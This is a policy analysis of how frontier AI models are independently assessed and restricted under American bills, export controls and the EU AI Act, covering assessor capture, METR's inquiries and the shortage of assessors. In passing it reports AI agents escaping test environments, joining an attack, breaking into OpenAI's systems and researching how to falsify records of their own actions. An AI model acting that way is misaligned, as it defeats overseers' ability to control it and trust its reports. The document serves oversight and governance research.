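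But assessors are experts in measurement. Someone who can tell whether a filter will work has no special insight into the value of faster drug discovery, or into how much risk the public should bear for it, and most of the figures on benefits would come from the developer. It would make more sense for the IVO to estimate how likely serious misuse is under a given release plan, and how much each safeguard reduces that likelihood. The Under Secretary, who answers to elected officials, would then decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

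The Secretary of Commerce could use the bill's emergency power without this weighing, by finding only that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is loose because it requires the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending. A model that might contribute to a disaster in several years could arguably qualify. Courts would probably interpret "imminent" as requiring more urgency, but Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm itself be likely soon.

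### Who hears about a result, and how fast

The developer and the Under Secretary would ordinarily receive the IVO's report at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to judge that answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days.

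If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. Developers would also have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. If lives were in immediate danger, developers would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The 72 hours for a referral start when the IVO makes its determination, not when the worrying test takes place. In the network example, the assessor might reasonably spend three weeks searching the logs for cheating and having a second team rerun the tasks, and the authority might hear nothing during that time. A short notice, marked as unconfirmed, would let officials arrange their own checks and ask the developer to postpone the release.

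Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially through the same channel as developers. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public, including one from an independent researcher who noticed a danger first.

### From a referral to an emergency order

After a referral, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide.

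A provisional order would last at most 45 days. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a final order, which would require a full written finding and last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. An order could stop development, release or internal use, or apply only to certain users. It would also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, unless it exempted them. The civil penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

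The Secretary would bear the burden of proof at the hearing but could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer could lose 45 days of sales without getting an independent ruling. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

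The FRONTIER Act also requires a written technical assessment before the Secretary makes the full finding, but only if the Secretary has published test methods that bear on the danger. The assessment must apply those methods. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any, which Congress could prevent by requiring publication.

The public would see final orders, with redactions. The bill requires the Secretary to send provisional orders to congressional committees within three days but not to publish them, so customers could lose access to a model for weeks without an official explanation.

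### Export controls as a substitute

The American voluntary framework gives officials no stated power to delay a release. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June, it used export controls instead. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The ban therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

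Asokan (2026) reports in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* that the department was concerned the models were vulnerable to jailbreaking, the use of prompts to get a model past its safeguards. Export controls are poorly suited to that problem because they restrict users by nationality, and an American criminal can jailbreak a model as easily as a foreign criminal can. The controls stopped both only because Anthropic had to cut off access for everyone.

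The government and Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to measures meant to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a term that could cover much more than resistance to jailbreaking. Without a published test result or criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the models passed a test or the company made a concession.

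The government can fairly reply that it acted quickly, obtained better safeguards and had no law designed for the purpose. If the jailbreaks were as dangerous as it feared, 18 days of lost service may have been justified.

Such a decision is hard to contest. A developer can negotiate or apply for an export licence, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although constitutional claims remain possible. Customers have even less influence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. These would prepare them for another ban but would not help them challenge it.

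Londoño asks whether a developer that makes a false safety claim and still gets government approval can be liable for the damage. The voluntary framework's secrecy leaves injured customers unsure whether it can.

The FRONTIER Act would limit the use of substitutes. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue if a federal actor restricted its model on that ground in any other way. But officials who gave another reason, such as keeping technology from China, might still be able to use export controls.

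### Evaluation and enforcement in the European Union

The European Commission has more direct powers under the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it may evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, or access to its source code, its weights or the servers that host it, and this access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which keeps the Commission's test items secret from the company.

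The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It must consider, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any model provider in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do this, it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act, so a dangerous result alone may not be enough.

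Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. The developer can later challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints, and they have a right to comment before the Commission closes a case that began with a complaint. The regulation gives ordinary users no such right.

### The scientific panel

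Outside experts on the AI Act's scientific panel can also start the process. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose 60 members are appointed for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and their declarations of interest are public.

The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. TNW reports that an alert triggers the Commission's investigative powers. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must include the panel's reasons and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of its members support the request. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, may refuse the request.

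This gives people outside government a formal way to raise a danger that officials have missed. The panel still cannot restrict a model, and it needs a source of evidence. An assessor's restricted report could be one, if the rules let the panel see it.

### The EU's first cases

The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It later looked into the agents that had left their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

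*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

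The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act's exemption for research covers testing. Some lawyers argue that it does, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. If the lawyers are right, however, the Commission's powers will be weakest when testers run models without safeguards.

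Almost five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, the Commission had not opened proceedings. That pace is reasonable for deciding on a fine but far too slow for deciding on a release. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support every available step, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to develop the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

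### Mandatory testing by the Energy Department

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in Energy Department testing. According to Biometric Update, developers would have to provide code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model, even as open source, unless its developer was complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

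The ban applies only to developers that don't take part in the programme, so a developer could submit its model, receive an alarming risk report and still release the model. The department would use its results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which could include licensing and, if superintelligence looked likely, even nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

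This approach suits a government that does not yet know which results should block a release. It would collect evidence from every leading developer, including those that would never volunteer. But it would leave officials without a specific power to act if one of the first tests revealed an urgent danger. Daniel Ho of Stanford argues that lawmakers should pair testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would require such reports.

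### When the decisive evidence is secret

Suppose the case against the network model rests on the held-out tasks it solved and an intelligence report that a criminal group is trying to obtain the model. The route to a decision would determine what the developer could learn and contest.

| Route | Who could stop the release | Developer's access to the evidence | Developer's way to contest | Role of the public |
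|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | Everything the Secretary relied on, if it requests a hearing | A hearing, then a federal court after a final order | Can report incidents and read redacted final orders |
| Voluntary framework and export controls | Nobody under the framework; the Commerce Department through export controls | Whatever officials choose to share | Negotiation, a licence application or a constitutional claim | Can request records, so far without success |
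| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The documents behind the findings, with some redactions; outside lawyers and experts can see more | A written reply, then the EU's courts | Companies that build on the model can complain |
| Energy Department bill | Nobody on the basis of a result alone | A risk report, though some tests would be classified | The ordinary courts | Depends on what Congress makes public |

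The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for classified information at the hearing and sets up no procedure for handling it. The Secretary might have to either show the intelligence report to the developer's cleared lawyers or leave it out and rely on the test alone. Congress could allow unclassified summaries, as judges already do in criminal cases.

The EU's rules handle commercial secrets more carefully. A limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file if they do not work for the developer and do not share what they learn with it. They could check whether a disputed hacking task was faulty without showing it to the people who train the model. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. The right of access also excludes confidential information and internal documents from national authorities, which might include the intelligence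 report. The Commission could still disclose whatever it needed to prove its case.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are too dangerous for their planned release, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. For every 100 models tested, it will flag on average 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 acceptable ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. When dangerous models are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly good test can be false.

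A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 81% of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. The improvement would be smaller if two teams used the same tasks, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. An authority that acted only after two failures would also miss almost one dangerous model for every 100 models tested, compared with one for every 200 if it relied on the first test alone.

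A false alarm costs the developer revenue and can cut off hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model. If the model is good at hacking, people who repair software also lose a tool. Repeated false alarms would make officials less willing to act on the next warning and developers less willing to cooperate.

A missed danger could kill many people, and officials cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. They can, however, lift a mistaken restriction within days. They therefore have reason to restrict a model after a single failed test if the developer is about to publish the weights, provided that the restriction is short and a second team starts checking the result at once. If the model will stay on the developer's servers, tighter filters or a smaller group of users may be enough during the check.

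The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of order roughly follow this logic: a 45-day order can rest on weaker evidence, while a 90-day order requires a full finding. But the Act gives developers several ways to contest a restriction and no one a way to contest a refusal to impose one. An IVO that made a referral would have no right to a written answer from the Secretary. Congress could require the Secretary to explain any refusal to the IVO and the congressional committees within a few days, with a classified annex if necessary.

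## Capture: when assessors or testing bodies lose independence

When a test result can delay a product worth billions of dollars, several parties have a reason to influence it. Capture occurs when an assessor or authority starts to favour the interests of those it should check, or of those who control it, and it can happen without bribery or falsified results. A developer can capture an assessor by choosing and paying it, or by controlling what it sees and publishes. Politicians and companies can also influence the public authority that sets the rules.

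### How a result can shift without a lie

In the network test, the model solved 96 of 400 tasks (24%), which put it narrowly above the 20% threshold. Suppose five accredited assessors could run this test. All are honest, but some are better at drawing out a model's abilities, so their typical scores for this model vary around 24% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the authority picks an assessor at random, the average result is 24%. If the developer knows which of the five tends to score lowest and hires that one, the average result is about 19.3%, because the lowest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The verdict then changes from "above the threshold" to "inconclusive", even though no assessor misreports its findings.

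Payment can have a similar effect by influencing small decisions. An assessor that hopes for another contract may stop looking for better prompts a few days early, or give the developer the benefit of the doubt on one disputed task, which would be enough to make the network result inconclusive.

A developer that controls access can allow ten days of testing instead of twenty, or decide which months of records an investigator may read. The assessor's report is then accurate but based on less evidence. If the developer also controls publication, it can keep every statement in the report true while removing the evidence that would have let readers disagree with the conclusion.

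Influencing the authority that sets the threshold changes every result at once. If officials raised the threshold to 30%, the model's score on the same 96 tasks would fall clearly below it. A second assessor could discover that the first was lenient, but it would also apply the new threshold.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

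The researchers and the regulator ran the experiment for two years with 473 plants, leaving 240 under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technical staff also repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after each auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these "back-checks".

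Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The false reports therefore had more to do with the auditors' incentives than with their skill or character.

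The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction that came mostly from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could close them.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment, the central pool or the back-checks would have achieved alone. The results still convinced Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015.

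### What carries over to a field with few assessors

The old Gujarat system closely resembles the systems American legislators are building for AI. Under Illinois's SB 315, developers choose their auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, very large developers would hire their own licensed assessors. The lesson about incentives probably applies well to AI, but the remedies are harder to transfer, for three reasons.

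Back-checks work best on measurements that someone else can repeat. A technician can take a second reading at a chimney the next day, and a second team can rerun an automated hacking test on the same version of a model. But if a second team disagrees with an assessor's conclusion that a company's safety management is adequate, the two may simply have different standards.

Back-checks also deter less when each assessor does few assessments. If an authority repeats one assessment in five at random, an auditor who does 15 a year has a 96% chance of being checked at least once. An AI assessor that does three a year has a 49% chance. To raise that to 96%, the authority would have to repeat about two assessments in three.

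Random assignment is also weaker when there are few assessors. Perhaps only two or three organisations can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so every developer would soon be assigned each of them again. An assessor might go easy on a company to keep good relations for their next assignment, even if it had no say in when that would come. Random assignment would still prevent developers from shopping for the most lenient assessor, but they would have less to gain from shopping. With only two assessors, the developer in the earlier example would gain about 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7.

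### Boeing's inspectors

Some aviation inspectors have depended for their whole careers on the company they were inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the certification of new aircraft to manufacturers' employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing engineers checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if that training proved necessary. According to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling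 it new could mean more certification and training work. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. The description was defensible, since MCAS did build on an existing function, but it drew attention away from the part that most needed checking. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, killing 346 people.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

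Delegation explains only part of the failure. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and an independent inspector might have believed them too. But Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, draws a reasonable lesson for New York's AI law: a company that pays an assessor and decides whether to rehire it has considerable influence over the assessor's findings. Schwab would let developers choose their own assessors only for a transitional period of about 18 months, while the state sets up accreditation.

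### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

AI assessors have mostly avoided direct payment. METR took no fee for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but it used $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inquiry's tool, subject and funding all came from OpenAI, as TNW pointed out.

OpenAI also had a large say over the inquiry's scope and publication, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company set the dates the investigators could examine and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to its own systems, and its handling of the affair. It could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 verbatim quotes, so the investigators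 had to paraphrase some of the others.

In a footnote to the published report, METR explains that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, and few organisations would have volunteered to disclose this. But the admission shows that dependence on access can influence careful people even when they have no money at stake.

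The inquiry also showed signs of independence. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to give them more complete records after they had noted gaps. The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 agents had joined the attack, and agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

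The published findings are therefore probably sound within their scope. The larger problem is that the investigators could not pursue some questions. OpenAI's staff had let testing continue after a warning in June, and nobody outside the company has published an independent investigation of why.

METR's terms improved over the summer. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the text. By August, OpenAI could still redact, but METR could describe the terms and say whether important material was missing.

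### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

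The November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of this arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR published a table of the important items it could and could not discuss, which is much better than omitting evidence without saying so. However, METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Readers cannot examine that evidence and interpret it for themselves.

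Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, which a fully captured assessor would be unlikely to do. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

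Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants.

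The last point is the strongest because it would apply to any assessor, even an honest one. Social ties are harder to avoid in a field where few people have the necessary skills, and disclosing them at least lets readers take them into account. Commercial ties may become a bigger problem as large firms enter the field. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's models. No public evidence suggests that this has affected an assessment, but Accenture would lose business if Anthropic's models had to be withdrawn.

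Some people close to the work doubt that independence is enough. Cotra (2026), who was one of the investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an assessor's opaque judgement. Companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, outsiders need to see the evidence even when they fully trust the assessor, because other researchers may notice what the assessor missed.

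Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more forgiving of the November redactions. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to people whose access Anthropic could not withdraw, though few members of Congress could interpret it without expert staff.

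### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors often learn from employees what to ask for, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely employees can talk. On 9 October, the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared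 the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can share too much even with a trusted assessor. But whoever is right, if other employees are unsure what they may tell an assessor, their safest course is to say nothing, and the assessor will hear only what the company officially provides.

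An authority could reduce this uncertainty by requiring each developer to state in writing what staff may discuss with an accredited assessor, and by forbidding retaliation against staff who stay within those limits. Some confidential information would probably leak as a result, but the assessor's duty of confidentiality would limit the damage.

### The White House and the testing centre

The American testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has become more involved in running it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited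 both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. The administration had hired and fired that director's predecessor within days in April.

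The evidence for the new reporting line comes from anonymous sources, none of whom alleged that anyone had changed a test result. But the centre's public reports have been paused since June, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone softened a finding.

White House involvement is not always capture. Someone accountable should decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and voters elected the president, not the centre's scientists. The problem arises when the people who make that decision can also influence the measurement. If a president allows the release of a model that scored 24%, others can criticise that decision. But if officials have the centre stop testing when the model scores 15%, critics will not know that officials made a decision.

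Companies have also had a privileged role in writing the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework that the public has never seen. Consulting them was sensible because they know their models best, but without the draft, outsiders cannot see which provisions changed after the companies commented, or why.

### What each remedy would block

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
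|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | An assessor's fear of losing income | Control of access; influence by whoever runs the pool | A levy on developers |
| Assigned assessors | Shopping for a lenient assessor | Reluctance to offend a developer that the assessor will meet again | A poorer match of skills |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows over years | Pressure on each new assessor | New teams must learn the company's systems |
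| Back-checks | Leniency from any motive | Mistakes that both teams make; judgements with no agreed answer | A second test and longer access |
| Publication rights | Unexplained cuts by the developer | Evidence that is too dangerous to publish | Developers may share less if access is voluntary |
| Revocation | Serious or repeated misconduct | Small favours that nobody detects; political misuse | The loss of a scarce assessor |
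| Yearly review by congressional auditors | Hidden dependence across the market | Individual results; steering of the authority | Expert staff, and a delay of up to a year |

Pooled fees need not be expensive. If ten inquiries a year each used as much computing as METR's did, the computing would cost about $4 million a year. A developer counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act only if it spends an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so one such company could cover that cost with about 0.1% of its AI spending.

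Pooled funding would not have made METR's inquiry independent of OpenAI, because the investigators also needed unusually high limits on how fast they could query OpenAI's models. They could have used another company's model to read the records, but OpenAI might well have refused to send confidential transcripts to a rival's servers. An open-weight model on the investigators' own machines would avoid both problems, although it would probably analyse the records less well.

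For the yearly compliance audit, the FRONTIER Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules do not directly cover licensed assessors (IVOs), and the Under Secretary would regulate their conflicts of interest later. Gujarat's experience suggests such rules are too weak if the assessor can still hope for a contract next year. Congress could have the Under Secretary assign each developer an assessor licensed for the relevant field, and let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest.

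Rotating assessors loses some of the benefit of deep access, because a team that has spent a year inside a company knows where to look. American law compromises on audits of listed companies by requiring the lead partner to step down after five years but letting the firm stay. For AI, a limit of two or three years would make more sense because the companies change so quickly.

The bill is stronger on access. A very large developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to give an IVO reasonably necessary information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits on its work. These provisions would remove the weakness that Gyges identifies in voluntary arrangements. The developer would still redact the public version of the report. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could have a redaction reviewed within 30 days,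 but the IVO could not. This gap seems needless, since the IVO knows best which evidence its conclusions depend on. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom of information requests.

The threat of losing a licence will deter assessors from doing small favours only if someone is likely to detect them. Suppose an assessor expects to gain $2 million in future work by pleasing a developer, and would lose $10 million if it lost its licence. Considering only the money, it would stay honest only if it thought the chance of detection was above 20%. If the authority repeats one assessment in five, and the second team notices leniency half the time, the chance is only 10%. To deter the assessor, the authority would have to repeat more than two in five.

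It should also use a published random rule to choose which assessments to repeat. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a repeat at any time, which is useful after an incident. But an official who disliked a result could keep ordering new assessments until one came out differently.

Under the bill, the GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out, and how independent they were from the AI industry. It could notice, for example, that one assessor earned most of its income from a single developer, but it would need access to contracts and restricted reports to find subtler problems.

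The review would not have to examine whether the Under Secretary was independent of the White House. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term for the post. A fixed term might help, though in 2025 President Trump removed members of several American agencies before their fixed terms ended. Congress would be better protected if it required IVOs to send their full reports to its cleared staff at the same time as to the Under Secretary. An official could still overrule an assessor, but could not hide the disagreement from Congress.

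## Concentration: few assessors, one shared method and one gatekeeper

Concentration is dependence on very few assessors, methods or officials. A testing system with this weakness can fail even if everyone in it is honest and independent. For example, if only one team can test for biological dangers, nobody can catch its mistakes or take over when it is busy. Concentration also makes capture easier, because there are fewer people to influence.

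### How many bodies can test a frontier model

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues named four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government ones (the American centre and the British institute) as examples. The consultancy Accenture has since begun work as an evaluator at Anthropic. The European Commission can run its own evaluations, and the NSA decides which models meet the classified benchmark. Perhaps 10 to 20 organisations, including universities and smaller firms, could seriously test a frontier model. This estimate is rough because no public register exists yet.

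Far fewer assessors can test for any particular danger. SecureBio specialises in biology, Irregular in hacking and Apollo Research in scheming. With the two government institutes, each field has perhaps three or four experienced bodies. In any month, some of them will have a conflict of interest, lack a clearance or be busy with another model.

Demand could easily exceed this supply. If six developers each release three major models a year, and two assessors test every model in each of three fields, the system needs 108 assessments a year. A team that takes two months for each one, including preparation and writing, can do six a year, so the system would need 18 teams. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, assumed that a single threat might need up to a dozen auditors. The 18 teams would then need as many as 216 people.

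### What keeps new assessors out

Tests that use secret threat information require clearances for the company as well as its staff, and an American company cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, which favours firms that officials already know.

Computing is expensive too. If an assessor ran the network test's 400 tasks with 50 million tokens each, the model would process 20 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one run would cost $100,000 and five runs would cost $500,000. An assessor avoids this cost if the developer provides free use of its models, but that depends on the developer's goodwill.

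Staff are probably the hardest to find. A biology test needs people who understand both laboratory work and language models, and developers can usually pay them more than a non-profit can. Former employees of a developer may still own its shares, which should disqualify them from assessing it.

A newcomer also needs access to models to build a reputation, and developers decide who gets access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. It also cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed evaluators with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) raises the concern that if this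 becomes normal, independent evaluation may come to serve developers' needs more than the public's. Embedding could also worsen the shortage of assessors, since a team that spends months inside one company is not testing other companies' models.

Stein and colleagues suggest a partial way around the access problem. Assessors can develop their tests on open models, which they can test without anyone's permission, and later apply those tests to closed ones. This would let a new firm demonstrate its skill before any developer agreed to work with it.

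### The market for large-company audits

Financial auditing has had a similar shortage for decades. A multinational company needs an auditor with staff in many countries, which usually means Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office reported that these four firms audited 98% of American public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion.

There were five such firms until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over the destruction of documents about Enron, an energy company whose accounts it had approved. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005, too late to save it. Also in 2005, KPMG admitted to helping clients evade tax, and prosecutors let it avoid a trial by paying $456 million and accepting an outside monitor. Many observers thought the authorities feared reducing the four firms to three.

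An AI authority would face the same difficulty sooner. If only two licensed assessors could test for biological dangers, revoking one licence would leave every developer dependent on the other. Assessors would know this, so the threat of revocation would deter them less.

Unlike a major accountancy firm, an AI assessor does not need offices around the world and can specialise in one danger, so a small firm could compete for the most important work. But accountancy has thousands of smaller firms and a standard route into the profession, both of which AI assessment lacks.

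### When two assessors miss the same danger

A second assessor adds protection only if its mistakes differ from the first assessor's. Suppose each has a chance p of missing a dangerous ability, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the assessors always miss the same things. The chance that both miss the danger is

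p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance that both assessors miss the danger if their misses are unrelated, and the rest is the chance added by shared error. If p is 0.2 and the misses are unrelated, both assessors miss the danger 4% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, both miss it 12% of the time, and the second assessor's chance of missing it once the first has missed it is 60% instead of 20%.

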